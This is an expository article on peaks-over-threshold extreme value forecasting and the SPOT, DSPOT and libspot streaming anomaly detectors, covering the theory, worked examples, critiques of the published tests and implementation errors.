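# Peaks-over-threshold forecasting of rare spikes and the choice of threshold

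## What a rare-spike forecast states, and the theory behind it

Peaks-over-threshold forecasting is a statistical method for estimating how high a quantity may climb on rare occasions. The quantity might be the water level at a sea dike, a bank's daily loss or the traffic on a network. The method belongs to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest and smallest values of a random quantity. A forecaster picks a fairly high threshold, fits a two-parameter curve to the observations above it, and uses that curve to estimate the chances of even higher values. Hydrologists, insurers and financial risk managers have long worked this way. In 2017 an algorithm called SPOT extended the method to monitoring live data.

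The forecast pairs a level with a probability and does not predict when the next spike will occur. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017) introduced SPOT in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*. They look for a level z_q that the next value will exceed with probability at most q, where the user can make q as small as desired. The probability q is the risk, and z_q is the alarm level. In their illustration, the values are wave heights and z_q is the height of the dike. A risk of 0.0001 means one crossing in 10,000 values on average, so a sensor that reports every minute would cross its alarm level about once a week even when nothing is wrong.

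### Levels that nobody has observed

Sorting the past values and counting down from the top to find z_q works for moderate risks but fails for small ones, because the estimate cannot exceed the largest value in the sample. Pasche and Engelke (2022), in *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression*, simulated samples of 1,000 values and found that quantiles estimated this way fell clearly below the true ones at levels beyond 99.9%, where the expected number of values above the true quantile is less than one.

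The shortfall is equally bad for any continuous distribution, provided that the values are independent. As del Castillo and Puig (2025) recall in *Evaluating probabilities without model risk*, the next value exceeds the maximum of n earlier ones with probability 1/(n + 1). An alarm set at the largest of 1,000 values therefore goes off about ten times as often as a user who asked for q = 0.0001 intended. Only about one in ten samples of 1,000 contains any value above the true 1-in-10,000 level.

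Del Castillo and Puig assume little about the distribution beyond a finite mean and no negative values. From n values with maximum M, they estimate that the chance of exceeding a level ν above M is at most M/(nν). This bound is conservative. With 1,000 values and a target probability q = 0.0001, it puts the alarm level at ten times the largest value on record, which few dike builders could afford. The bound can also fail. At the maximum itself it holds in 63% of samples, and raising that to 99.3% means multiplying the bound by five.

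The usual alternative is to assume a familiar distribution, most often the Gaussian or bell curve, and calculate its tail. The bulk of the data determines the fit, so it can be poor in the tail, which is the part the forecast concerns. Del Castillo and Puig report that a Gaussian fitted to the returns of the Dow Jones index gives a loss above 10% a probability of 1.46 × 10^−17. The index had two such losses in March 2020. In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that, under a bell curve, a loss of five standard deviations should occur once in about 13,900 years, and one of 25 standard deviations once in 1.3 × 10^135 years. The bell shape may not be the only source of error, since a standard deviation estimated in calm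 months is also too small for turbulent ones.

### From dikes to a theorem

Dutch engineers learned the weakness of the counting method from the flood of 1953. Builders had set a dike's height at the highest recorded water level plus about half a metre, according to *The 1953 Great Flood*, a chapter of *Risk Revealed* by Embrechts, Hofert and Chavez-Demoulin. On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm surge reached 3.85 metres above the Dutch reference level at Hoek van Holland, and the flood killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. Extreme value theory already existed. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) traces it to work by Fisher and Tippett in 1928 and Gnedenko in 1943 on block maxima, the largest values of successive blocks of data. P. J. Wemelsfelder had also found, in 1939, that the frequency of high tides at Hoek van Holland fell exponentially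 with height. But when the mathematician David van Dantzig, an adviser to the government's Delta Committee, reviewed that finding in *Mathematical Problems Raised by the Flood Disaster 1953* (1954), he conceded that the exponential curve had no theoretical foundation. Two decades later, Laurens de Haan worked out part of that foundation in Amsterdam in *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times* (1971), and he and A. A. Balkema followed with *Residual Life Time at Great Age* (1974). James Pickands arrived at the result in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* (1975). Davison and Smith turned it into a general statistical method in 1990, the same year that de Haan returned to the sea dikes in *Fighting the arch–enemy with mathematics*.

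The theorem concerns excesses. Take a high level u, the working threshold. An observation above u is an exceedance, and the amount by which it passes u is its excess. (Siffer and colleagues write t for u and call the excesses peaks.) The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, in words, is that excesses over a high enough threshold follow nearly the same kind of distribution whatever the distribution of the original data. In symbols, there is a scale σ(u) and a constant ξ such that, as u rises towards the upper end of the distribution,

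P( (X − u)/σ(u) > x | X > u ) → (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ) for x > 0.

When ξ = 0 the right-hand side becomes e^(−x), and when ξ is negative it is zero once 1 + ξx falls below zero. For a fixed high u, forecasters therefore approximate the chance that an excess is larger than y by (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), the tail of the generalised Pareto distribution (GPD) with shape ξ and scale σ.

The theorem requires that the largest of n values, suitably shifted and rescaled, settle into a fixed, non-degenerate distribution as n grows. Statisticians then say that the data lie in the "max-domain of attraction" of an extreme-value distribution. *A sub-asymptotic model for bivariate threshold exceedances* (2026) notes that this condition is equivalent to the theorem's conclusion. According to Pickands, all common continuous distributions meet the condition. Some count distributions, including the Poisson, do not. Meeting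 the condition does not guarantee fast convergence, and Gaussian data approach their limit very slowly.

Why this curve and no other? De Haan's 1971 argument starts from a light bulb that has already burned for u hours, so that its remaining life is the excess over u. Suppose that for large u the remaining life, measured in some unit that may change with u, settles into one survival curve S. Now let the bulb last y units more. It is still an old bulb, so its remaining life must follow S again, though perhaps in a new unit A(y) times as long as the first. The chance of lasting y units and then x of the new ones is therefore

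S(y + xA(y)) = S(y)S(x).

Swapping x and y doesn't change the right-hand side, so it can't change the left-hand side either. Since S is strictly decreasing, y + xA(y) must equal x + yA(x) for all x and y, which requires A(y) = 1 + ξy for some constant ξ. Substituting this into the equation gives the exponential curve when ξ = 0 and the power curve (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ) otherwise, up to the choice of unit. De Haan considered only quantities without an upper limit, which rules out negative ξ, but the general theorem allows negative values.

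The same step contains the GPD's most useful property, threshold stability. If excesses over u follow a GPD exactly, excesses over any higher threshold v that observations can still pass follow one too, with the same shape ξ and with scale

σ_v = σ_u + ξ(v − u).

The shape thus belongs to the tail itself, while the scale depends on where the forecaster starts measuring.

### Three kinds of tail

When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and has no upper limit, as in the Pareto, Fréchet and Student-t distributions. Far out in the tail, the chance of exceeding a level falls as a power of that level. With ξ = 0.5, for example, doubling a very high level only divides the chance of exceeding it by four. A GPD has a finite mean only if ξ is below 1.

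When ξ is zero, the excesses are exponential in the limit, as they are for exponential, gamma and Gaussian data. The chance of exceeding a level then falls by the same factor each time the level rises by a fixed amount. For Wemelsfelder's tides, Van Dantzig gave a "halving height" of about 18 centimetres, meaning that the frequency of exceeding a level halved with each 18-centimetre rise. This corresponds to a GPD with ξ = 0 and σ of about 26 centimetres.

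A negative ξ means that the quantity has an upper limit, at u − σ/ξ. The uniform distribution is the textbook example. A forecaster who fits a negative ξ is claiming that no value will ever exceed that limit, and may accept the software's estimate without giving that claim enough thought.

Fitting the observed values cannot rule out a mechanism that has not yet affected them. In van Dantzig's example, someone throws a die many times and records the height of its highest point above the table, with a small measurement error. The results cluster tightly around one edge length, and any reasonable extrapolation makes a height of 1.4 edge lengths practically impossible. But if someone has ground down the die's edges and corners, it will occasionally come to rest on an edge, with its highest point at about 1.4 edge lengths. If that did not happen during the throws, the recorded heights contain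 no evidence that it can. The theorem does not remove this danger, because its limit concerns thresholds near the true upper end of the distribution, and a forecaster can place u only where there are data.

### From the fitted tail to the alarm level

Given n observations, N_u of them above u, and estimates of ξ and σ, the alarm level takes two steps. A value can pass a level z above u only if it passes u first, so the two probabilities multiply. The share N_u/n estimates the chance of passing u, and the GPD supplies the rest:

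P(X > z) ≈ (N_u/n) · (1 + ξ(z − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Now set the left-hand side equal to q, write z_q for z and solve:

z_q = u + (σ/ξ)[(qn/N_u)^(−ξ) − 1].

For ξ = 0 the same steps give z_q = u + σ ln(N_u/(qn)). The formula applies only when q is smaller than N_u/n. For larger q, the level lies below u, and counting observations is enough to estimate it.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 values lie above u = 10 and that σ = 2. The alarm levels for three shapes are then:

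| Shape ξ | Passed once in 1,000 values | Once in 10,000 | Once in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15.4 | 17.1 | 18.9 |
| 0 | 17.8 | 22.4 | 31.6 |
| 0.2 | 21.9 | 34.7 | 87.1 |

Levels in the first row cannot exceed 20. At a probability of one in a thousand, about the limit of what 1,000 values can show directly, the highest level in the table is about 40% above the lowest. At one in a million, it is more than four times the lowest. Small errors in ξ, which is estimated from 50 numbers, therefore have little effect near the data but a large effect far from them.

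Even when the shape is not in dispute, a different estimate of the scale can change a forecast substantially. The halving height is the extra height that makes a flood half as likely. When van Dantzig's colleagues kept only the tides that came with dangerous depressions in the dangerous winter months, their estimate of it at Hoek van Holland rose from 18 to about 23 centimetres, with an upper confidence limit of 28.9. Making a flood ten times rarer takes 60 centimetres of extra dike if the halving height is 18 centimetres, 76 if it is 23, and 96 at the upper limit.

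Hydrologists usually express the risk as a return level, the level exceeded on average once in T years. With k independent readings a year, that is the alarm level for q = 1/(kT), so a 100-year level for daily data has a risk of 1 in 36,500 per day. The term is easy to misread. If the years are independent, a 100-year level has about a 63% chance of being crossed at least once in any century, and a crossing last year does not make next year safer. *The 1953 Great Flood* describes how the Delta Committee kept such figures out of its report because its members feared that the public would take "once every 125 000 years" as a promise of safety for the next 125,000 years, when it meant a 0.0008% chance every year. The committee chose a standard of 1 in 10,000 years, which it translated into a dike of 5 metres at Hoek van Holland, compared with the roughly 6 metres Van Dantzig had recommended.

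### Two thresholds, and two kinds of forecast

Writers often call both u and z_q "the threshold", which can mislead. The abstract of the SPOT paper describes a method that needs no hand-set thresholds. That is true of z_q, which the formula gives once the user has chosen q, but the method still needs a working threshold, u. Siffer and colleagues suggest setting it at a high empirical quantile of the first batch of data. In the example above, 50 of 1,000 values exceed u = 10, and these are used only for the fit. With ξ = 0 and q = 0.0001, only a value above 22.4 would raise an alarm. Changing q moves z_q but not u, while changing u alters the data in the fit and so moves z_q in a way that is hard to predict.

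Everything so far describes a marginal forecast: a single level, for all times, from the overall distribution of the data. A conditional forecast gives the level for the next value in the light of what the forecaster knows now, such as yesterday's rain. Its formula has the same form, except that u, σ and ξ become functions of the current information x. The threshold u(x) is typically an intermediate quantile, a moderately high quantile at a level τ0 such as 90%, so that 1 − τ0 replaces N_u/n:

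z_q(x) = u(x) + (σ(x)/ξ(x))[(q/(1 − τ0))^(−ξ(x)) − 1].

The two can differ greatly on the same day. Pasche and Engelke fitted a neural network of this kind to data from 1930 to 1958 on the river Aare, which flows through Bern, and tested it on the flood of August 2005. On 21 August the network put the chance that the next day's flow would pass the static 100-year level at 920 times the everyday chance of 1 in 36,500, or about 2.5%. The river passed that level on 22 August. A 2.5% chance is a strong reason to issue a warning but too low to announce that a flood is coming, and one event cannot settle whether 2.5% was the right number.

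The marginal probability is the average of the conditional ones over all kinds of day, so both forecasts can be correct. Which one to use depends on the decision. Dike builders need a marginal level because a dike has to stand for decades and cannot be raised at short notice, while a flood office deciding whether to warn a town needs a conditional forecast for tomorrow. The marginal forecast also assumes that the distribution stays the same. At Bern the size of the largest floods changed in the 1990s for no clearly identified reason, and a level fitted to earlier years does not account for the change.

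## SPOT: fitting the tail and updating the alarm level on a stream

A network monitor may receive a thousand values a second, too many for anyone to refit the tail by hand. SPOT (Streaming Peaks-Over-Threshold) automates the marginal forecast for a stream whose distribution stays the same. It combines the formula for z_q with a rule for which new values can change the fit.

### Calibration, then three cases

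Siffer and colleagues start from a calibration batch of about 1,000 values. SPOT sets the working threshold u at the 98% quantile of the batch, which leaves 20 values above it. It fits a GPD to the 20 excesses and computes z_q for the chosen risk q. Nobody labels the batch or checks it for anomalies. From then on, each new value falls into one of three cases:

| Where the value lies | What SPOT does | n | N_u | z_q |
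|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above z_q | Raises an alarm and leaves the value out of the model | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Between u and z_q | Stores the excess as a new peak and refits the GPD | +1 | +1 | recomputed |
| At or below u | Counts the value and drops it | +1 | unchanged | unchanged until the next peak |

SPOT suits a stream because its model consists of two counts and a list of excesses. It reads each value once, and about 98% of values require only one comparison with each threshold and one addition.

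### One equation instead of two unknowns

The expensive step is the fit. SPOT uses maximum likelihood, which picks the shape and scale that make the observed excesses most probable. For excesses Y_1, Y_2, … above u, this means maximising

ℓ(ξ, σ) = −N_u ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ ln(1 + ξY_i/σ).

No formula gives the maximum directly, and a numerical search over two parameters can wander off or stall. Scott Grimshaw showed in 1993 how to reduce the problem to one unknown, the ratio x = ξ/σ. Hold x fixed and replace σ with ξ/x. Setting the derivative with respect to ξ to zero then gives

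ξ = the average of ln(1 + xY_i),

so once x is known, ξ follows by averaging and σ by division. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero leaves a single condition:

A(x) · B(x) = 1,

where A(x) is the average of 1/(1 + xY_i) and B(x) is 1 plus the average of ln(1 + xY_i). Each solution x is a candidate, and the candidate with the highest likelihood wins.

The value x = 0 solves the equation for any data, since A and B both equal 1 there. It corresponds to the exponential tail, ξ = 0, whose best scale is the mean excess. Other solutions can be negative or positive. Negative ones must be greater than −1/Y_max, where Y_max is the largest excess, so that every logarithm has a positive argument. For positive ones, Grimshaw derived an upper limit of 2(Ȳ − Y_min)/Y_min², where Ȳ is the mean excess and Y_min the smallest.

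Siffer and colleagues tried to shorten the positive stretch. Their Proposition 4.1 puts every positive solution at or above 2(Ȳ − Y_min)/(ȲY_min), and SPOT therefore searches one interval from −1/Y_max to 0 and a second between the two positive limits. The proposition is wrong. Its proof combines two correct inequalities, and for positive x they reduce to

x²ȲY_min + 2x(Ȳ − Y_min) ≥ 0,

which holds for every positive x and so excludes nothing. The paper has a minus sign in place of the plus. A small example confirms the error: for the excesses 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 20, the equation has a solution near x = 1.2, while the second interval starts at 19.6.

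The error matters most for heavy tails (ξ > 0), where the alarm level is hardest to get right. For these tails, a search confined to the two intervals misses the true solution and usually returns the exponential fit. The paper's Gaussian tests were unlikely to reveal the error, because a Gaussian tail above its 98% quantile is slightly shorter than exponential and its solution mostly lies in the first interval. A new implementation should search the whole range from zero to Grimshaw's upper limit, with starting points concentrated near zero.

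The search needs several starting points because nobody knows in advance how many solutions there are. Standard root-finders also need two points where the function has opposite signs, and these can be hard to find. Siffer and colleagues instead spread about ten points over each interval and minimise the sum of (A(x)B(x) − 1)² over all of them. Each point moves towards a nearby solution, so one run can find several. Their original code uses eight points in the two-sided version for drifting streams.

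### One batch by hand

Suppose that calibration on 1,000 values gives u = 10, N_u = 20, σ = 2 and ξ = 0.2, and that q = 0.0001. Then qn/N_u = 0.1/20 = 0.005, and

z_q = 10 + (2/0.2)(0.005^(−0.2) − 1) = 10 + 10 × 1.885 ≈ 28.9.

With the same scale and ξ = 0, z_q = 10 + 2 ln 200 ≈ 20.6. A value of 25 would be a new peak under the first fit but an alarm under this one.

A forecaster who switches to ξ = 0 must also refit the scale. Excesses that follow a GPD with ξ = 0.2 and σ = 2 have a mean of 2.5, so the exponential fit to them has σ = 2.5 and puts z_q at 23.2. The faulty search interval would produce this same fit, because the true solution is x = 0.1 but the second interval starts near 19 when the smallest excess is about 0.1. If the tail has ξ = 0.2, values pass 23.2 with probability 0.0003, three times the risk the user asked for.

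The table gives the result for four possible values of the next observation, number 1,001, assuming that the 20 calibration excesses are spread exactly as the fitted GPD implies.

| New value | Case | ξ | σ | z_q afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Normal | 0.20 | 2.00 | 28.9 |
| 14 | New peak | 0.15 | 2.18 | 27.9 |
| 25 | New peak | 0.34 | 2.10 | 41.9 |
| 30 | Alarm | 0.20 | 2.00 | 28.9 |

When a new peak arrives, SPOT raises n to 1,001 and N_u to 21, solves Grimshaw's equation again with the 21 excesses, and puts the two counts and the two refitted tail parameters into the formula for z_q. Updating the counts alone would raise the alarm level only to 29.1, so most of the increase comes from the refit.

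A new peak can lower the alarm level, as one at 14 does. Under the old fit, about one peak in five passes 14, so the new one adds weight to the middle of the tail, and the refit raises the scale but lowers the shape. Only one peak in a hundred passes 25, so when one of 21 peaks does, the shape jumps to 0.34 and the alarm level rises by 13 units. A value of 30 would be stronger evidence of a heavy tail, but it changes neither the fit nor the alarm level because it lies above z_q.

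### What the tests measured

Siffer and colleagues first tested SPOT on data for which they knew the true alarm level. They generated streams of 15,000 independent Gaussian values and set q = 0.001, which makes the true level 3.09. They calibrated on the first 300, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 values, ran each setting 100 times, and averaged the relative error, the distance between SPOT's alarm level and 3.09 divided by 3.09. The error was low, fell as the stream went on, and approached the same value for every calibration size. They concluded that calibration size matters little as long as the batch yields enough peaks to fit, and they generally use about 1,000 values.

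The test is easy because, with u at the 98% quantile and q = 0.001, one exceedance in twenty passes the alarm level. After a few thousand values, the data include points on both sides of that level, so SPOT barely has to extrapolate. The error measure also makes large errors in the alarm rate look small. An algorithm that returned u, about 2.05, as its alarm level would have an error of only 34% but raise 20 times as many alarms as intended. An alarm level just 3% too low raises about 36% too many alarms.

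The second test used real network traffic from the MAWI archive, which holds a 15-minute capture for each day. A companion project, MAWILab, labels the anomalies in these captures. An attacker looking for open ports sends many SYN packets, which request a connection, so Siffer and colleagues computed the share of SYN packets in successive 50-millisecond windows. They calibrated SPOT on the last 1,000 windows of 17 August 2012 (2,000 according to their May 2017 slides) and ran it on the 18 August capture with q = 0.0001. SPOT caught 86% of the attack flows with a false-positive rate below 4%.

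That 4% does not contradict the risk of 0.01%, because the risk applies to windows, whereas the paper's rates apply to flows, the individual connections. Siffer and colleagues marked every flow in a flagged window as suspect, so harmless connections that share 50 milliseconds with a scan count as false positives. The rate also cannot confirm that q was right. At q = 0.0001, about 18,000 windows of ordinary traffic should yield roughly two false alarms, too few to check a probability. Siffer and colleagues also report that any q between 0.001 and 0.00001 kept detection high and false positives low. This tolerance is useful, but it means that we cannot use this capture to tell a good tail estimate from a mediocre one.

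SPOT did less well in an independent test by Li, Di and colleagues (2021), reported in *FluxEV*. They ran it with q = 0.001 on 29 series of performance indicators from internet companies, using the first half of each series for set-up and the second for testing. Precision, the share of alarms that were right, was 0.957, but recall, the share of labelled anomalies that SPOT found, was only 0.100. Li and colleagues attribute the misses to anomalies that lie within the normal range and only break a daily pattern. On series without such patterns, SPOT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.762, against 0.181 overall.

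The same figures suggest that the alarm levels were too high. If the labelled anomalies split evenly between the two halves, there were about 300 false alarms in nearly three million values, whereas q = 0.001 should have produced almost 3,000. One likely cause is that SPOT keeps spikes out of the fit only after calibration. A spike during calibration enters the fit and stays there permanently. The worked batch shows how much a single large peak can change the fit.

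Ehrlich, Callot and Aubet (2021), in *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series*, tested SPOT's probabilities by comparing the share of values beyond each predicted quantile with the intended share. On sine waves with heavy-tailed noise, the two differed by 0.9 percentage points on average, which is a lot when the shares are a few per cent. The error was about as large on counts of Twitter mentions of a stock. Both series violate SPOT's assumption of a constant distribution, so the results show how inaccurate SPOT can be when that assumption fails.

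Siffer and colleagues timed a Python version on a laptop, again with 100 Gaussian streams of 15,000 values. SPOT took 351 microseconds per value on average and 959 in the slowest run, which supports their claim of more than 1,000 values a second. Watching both the upper and the lower tail took 772 microseconds on average, and the slowest such run processed only about 580 values a second. Since only about one value in fifty triggers a refit, each refit must have taken roughly 18 milliseconds. SPOT stored 1.90% of the stream on average. Memory use and refit time increase as more peaks are stored, so Siffer and colleagues suggest capping the number of peaks.

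### A working threshold that never moves

SPOT sets u once, during calibration, and then keeps it fixed. Siffer and colleagues say that its exact value is not crucial as long as it is high enough and stays below z_q. This is easy to defend for sampling error. If 20 of 1,000 calibration values lie above u, the true chance of exceeding u may be 1.5% or 2.5% rather than 2%. This does little harm because SPOT keeps updating its estimate of that chance, N_u/n, as the stream goes on.

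The fixed threshold does more harm in the long run. After 200,000 values, about 4,000 lie above u, far more than the fit needs. The GPD would approximate the tail better above a higher threshold, which would still leave enough values to fit, but SPOT continues to fit the same 2% of the distribution. More data therefore reduce the variance of the estimate but not its bias. The problem is worse if the whole stream shifts upwards, because most values may then exceed u and the fit would no longer describe a tail.

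Some later versions do re-estimate u. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) sets u to the 98% quantile of each window of data and requires at least 30 excesses. It also smooths the alarm level and lets it change by at most 5% from one window to the next. The target probability is 0.01, half the share of values above u, so the alarm level sits near the median of those values and the GPD does almost no extrapolation.

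The Python package StreamAD moves u to the 20th-largest value on record. By default the record is the whole history, but the formula for z_q still uses 20 values out of a window of 200, so the alarm level climbs as the stream gets longer, even if nothing in the data has changed. StreamAD also makes a sign error when it fits the tail. It scores the exponential candidate at N_u(1 + ln Ȳ), but the log-likelihood is −N_u(1 + ln Ȳ). If the mean excess is above about 0.37 in the data's units, the exponential fit is chosen almost automatically.

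### Alarms that never reach the fit

SPOT leaves values above z_q out of later fits so that attacks and faults do not raise the alarm level. In a stream with no anomalies, however, the excluded values are ordinary ones that happened to be large. With u at the 98% quantile and q = 0.001, 2% of values exceed u and 0.1% exceed z_q, so SPOT discards about one peak in twenty, always the largest. The fitted tail is then too short and the alarm level too low. This is a deduction from the algorithm, not a published finding.

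The deduction goes further, because a lower alarm level discards more peaks. Let r(k) be the true chance that an ordinary value passes the alarm level after k values, and suppose for simplicity that the fit reproduces the proportions among the kept values exactly. SPOT then places its level so that a share q of the kept values lies above it. Had it kept everything, k·r(k) values would lie above that level. The ones missing are those that it flagged along the way, and their number is the sum of r over all values since calibration. Hence

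k·r(k) − (sum of r from n to k) = qk.

Treating k as continuous and differentiating gives r′(k) = q/k, and so

r(k) = q(1 + ln(k/n)).

The alarm rate on ordinary data thus grows by q each time the stream becomes 2.7 times as long, with no apparent upper limit. A GPD is less flexible than this idealised fit, and for an exponential tail with these settings, a first-order calculation gives an initial growth of about 0.6q instead of q. After 15,000 values, there are still roughly 2.5 to 4 times as many false alarms as the user asked for, and the alarm level for Gaussian data is about 10% too low.

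The published tests do not show this. The error in the 15,000-value test fell with time. The slides mentioned above, *Anomaly Detection with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017), repeat the test with 40 Gaussian streams of 200,000 values and plot average relative errors on a scale from 1% to 4%, whereas the deduction predicts about 15% or more. Perhaps those runs let every value enter the fit, a natural choice for checking the formula, but neither the paper nor the slides specify this. Both report the error without its sign and give no count of alarms.

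The reported memory use is indirect evidence of whether SPOT discarded alarms. If alarms occurred at the rate q, SPOT would store 1.9% of a one-sided stream and 3.8% of a two-sided one if it discarded them, or 2.0% and 4.0% if it kept them. The reported averages are 1.90%, which fits discarding, and 4.18%, which fits keeping. Single runs ranged from 1.40% to 2.70%, so these figures can't show which it did. The effect of discarding would be easy to measure directly by running SPOT with and without it on a long simulated stream without anomalies and comparing how often new values pass the two alarm levels.

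The effect also depends on the ratio of q to the share of values above u. With q = 0.0001 and u at the 98% quantile, SPOT discards one peak in 200 instead of one in 20, so the fitted tail loses much less.

A better remedy is to account for the missing values when fitting the tail. *Fitting tails affected by truncation* (2016) gives the likelihood for a GPD whose upper end has been cut off. It divides each excess's density by the probability of falling below the cut, so that the absence of larger values no longer counts as evidence of a short tail. The paper has to estimate the cut from the largest observation, but in SPOT the cut is known exactly, because it is the value of z_q when each peak arrived. N_u and n also need correcting, because both omit the alarms.

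### What libspot changes

libspot, a C library that extends the 2017 work, keeps the three cases and the fixed u but alters much around them. It stores only a set number of recent peaks, 200 in its standard example, and overwrites the oldest. This caps memory and lets the fitted tail adapt when its shape changes. libspot's *API* keeps the total counts N_u and n separately from the stored peaks, so the chance of passing u comes from the whole history while ξ and σ come from the latest 200 peaks. Under the deduction above, forgetting has a drawback: the calibration peaks are the only ones from which SPOT has not removed the largest, and they are the first to go.

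Discarding alarms is now optional and is on by default. libspot-rs, a Rust port of the library, shows that with the option off, every value above u enters the fit, however extreme, and the program no longer flags anything. Users who want both alarms and an untrimmed fit have to compare each value with z_q themselves before passing it to the program.

The library also changes the fit. libspot-rs, which follows the C code, tries two estimators and keeps the one with the higher likelihood. One is Grimshaw's. The other is the method of moments, which needs only the mean μ and variance S² of the excesses:

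ξ = ½(1 − μ²/S²), σ = ½μ(1 + μ²/S²).

The method of moments requires no search, and it can return a positive ξ that a faulty search would miss. But its estimate of ξ is always below 0.5, so it understates the heaviest tails. Li and colleagues tested both estimators in their own detector. On the performance indicators, the detector took 590 seconds with the method of moments and 2,526 with maximum likelihood, and the F1 scores were 0.790 and 0.788 respectively.

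Default settings vary widely between implementations, as a comparison with OATS's *Streaming Peaks-Over-Threshold (SPOT)*, from another Python library, shows:

| Version | q | u set at | Peaks kept | Fit | q as a share of values above u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 paper, Gaussian test | 0.001 | 98% quantile | all | maximum likelihood | 1 in 20 |
| libspot | 0.0001 | 99.8% quantile | latest 200 | better of the two | 1 in 20 |
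| OATS | 0.0001 | 95% quantile | memory of 2,000 | method of moments | 1 in 500 |

Several settings besides q therefore matter, and some users add another. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies SPOT to a forecasting model's anomaly scores and then multiplies the alarm level by a scaling factor. Unless that factor is 1, the scaled level is no longer the one that a score should exceed with probability q.

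libspot's high default for u also needs a larger calibration batch than its introduction suggests. libspot's *Get started* recommends a few thousand values, "like 2000", but at the 99.8% quantile 2,000 values leave only four peaks. The library's own guide to the parameters asks for at least a few dozen, which takes more than 10,000 values.

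## DSPOT: streams whose level drifts

SPOT suits only streams that keep the same distribution, and web traffic, voltages and share prices seldom do. If a stream's level swings smoothly between 0 and 10 each day, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 on top, nearly all the largest values come from the hours near the top of the swing. As a result, u is about 11 and, with q = 0.0001 and an accurate fit, z_q is about 13. A spike of eight standard deviations at the bottom of the swing reaches only 8, so SPOT treats it as normal. If the level were known at every moment, an alarm set 3.7 above it would have the same risk and would catch the spike.

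If the level instead rises above z_q and stays there, every reading raises an alarm, and z_q never moves because alarms are excluded from the fit.

The 2017 paper has a second algorithm, DSPOT (Drift SPOT), for streams whose level drifts. It applies SPOT to the difference between each value and a local average.

### The algorithm

DSPOT needs one more setting than SPOT, the window length d. It works as follows:

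1. Average the first d values to get a local mean, M.
2. For each of the next n values, record the difference X − M, then slide the window forward by one value and update M.
3. Calibrate SPOT on the n differences, which gives u and z_q.
4. For each new value X, apply SPOT's three cases to X − M. After an alarm, leave the window as it is. Otherwise, slide it to include X.

In the stream's own units, the alarm level is M + z_q, so it rises and falls with the local mean. M is the mean of the last d normal values, which may not be consecutive because alarms are excluded. As in SPOT, calibration has no protection against spikes, but in DSPOT an early spike can distort the mean as well as the fit.

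For example, suppose d = 5 and the last five normal values are 20, 21, 19, 20 and 20. Suppose also that 20 of the 1,000 calibration differences exceed u = 3, with a mean excess of 1, and that q = 0.0001. Setting ξ = 0 for simplicity makes σ equal to the mean excess, so z_q = 3 + ln 200 ≈ 8.3.

| Reading | M | X − M | Alarm level M + z_q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 28.3 | Alarm |
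| 21 | 20.0 | 1.0 | 28.3 | Normal |
| 25 | 20.2 | 4.8 | 28.5 | New peak |
| 25 | 21.0 | 4.0 | 29.5 | New peak |
| 25 | 22.2 | 2.8 | 30.8 | Normal |
| 25 | 23.2 | 1.8 | 31.8 | Normal |
| 25 | 24.2 | 0.8 | 32.8 | Normal |
| 30 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 33.6 | New peak |

The first reading of 30 raises an alarm, and DSPOT discards it. Had it entered the window, M would have risen to 22, and a second 30 right after it would have been only 8 above the mean, too little for an alarm. The move to 25 produces two peaks, and after five readings the mean has caught up. By then a reading of 30 is only a peak.

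Keeping values that raise alarms out of the window has a drawback, which Siffer and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose the level had moved to 29 instead of 25. The first 29 is 8.8 above the mean, so it raises an alarm and stays out of the window. The mean therefore remains at 20.2, the next 29 also raises an alarm, and the alarms continue as long as the level stays at 29. DSPOT adapts to gradual changes and small steps, but never to a step that passes z_q at once. A practical system needs a rule for restarting the window after several alarms in a row. Three should be enough if the differences are independent, since three in a row would then occur by chance with probability q³, or one in a trillion here.

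### Two demonstrations

Siffer and colleagues first ran DSPOT on a satellite's measurements of one component of the magnetic field in space, a noisy series whose level drifts. They date the data to 1995 and name the ACE satellite, which NASA launched in 1997, so either the date or the satellite must be wrong. They calibrated on the first 2,000 values and ran the algorithm on the other 15,801 with d = 450 and q = 0.001. The upper and lower bounds followed the signal, and some high peaks raised alarms, but after about minute 9,000 the upper bound was higher than it should have been.

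They attribute this to a change in the peaks, which tended to rise above the trend during the first 8,000 minutes and fall below it afterwards. DSPOT keeps every peak it has stored, so the early upward peaks kept the upper bound high after such peaks had become rare.

For the second demonstration, Siffer and colleagues used the share price of EDF, the French electricity company, on 9 February 2017. The price fell at 11:00, when EDF announced an explosion outside the nuclear zone of its Flamanville nuclear plant. They calibrated DSPOT on 1,062 one-minute prices from the three previous days and ran it on that day's 379 prices, with d = 10 and q = 0.001. DSPOT flagged the drop at around 11:00.

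The timing is good evidence that the alarm was a response to the fall. At q = 0.001, the chance of a false alarm on the lower side in any given ten minutes is about 1%. But Siffer and colleagues chose the day because they knew something had happened, and the fall was plain on the chart. Their slides put the explosion at 9:00, two hours earlier, so the alarm came when the news did and gave no advance warning. A fair test would also have run DSPOT on a few hundred uneventful days and counted the alarms.

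Nobody labelled the magnetic-field series, and the paper gives no count of alarms for it. With q = 0.001, about 16 alarms on each side would be normal in 15,801 readings even if nothing unusual happened, so the alarms on "high peaks" may be just the number expected at that setting. The bound that stayed too high is more useful, because a single series is enough to prove that a method can fail in a certain way. Estimating how often the method is right takes many series, or simulated ones with a known alarm level.

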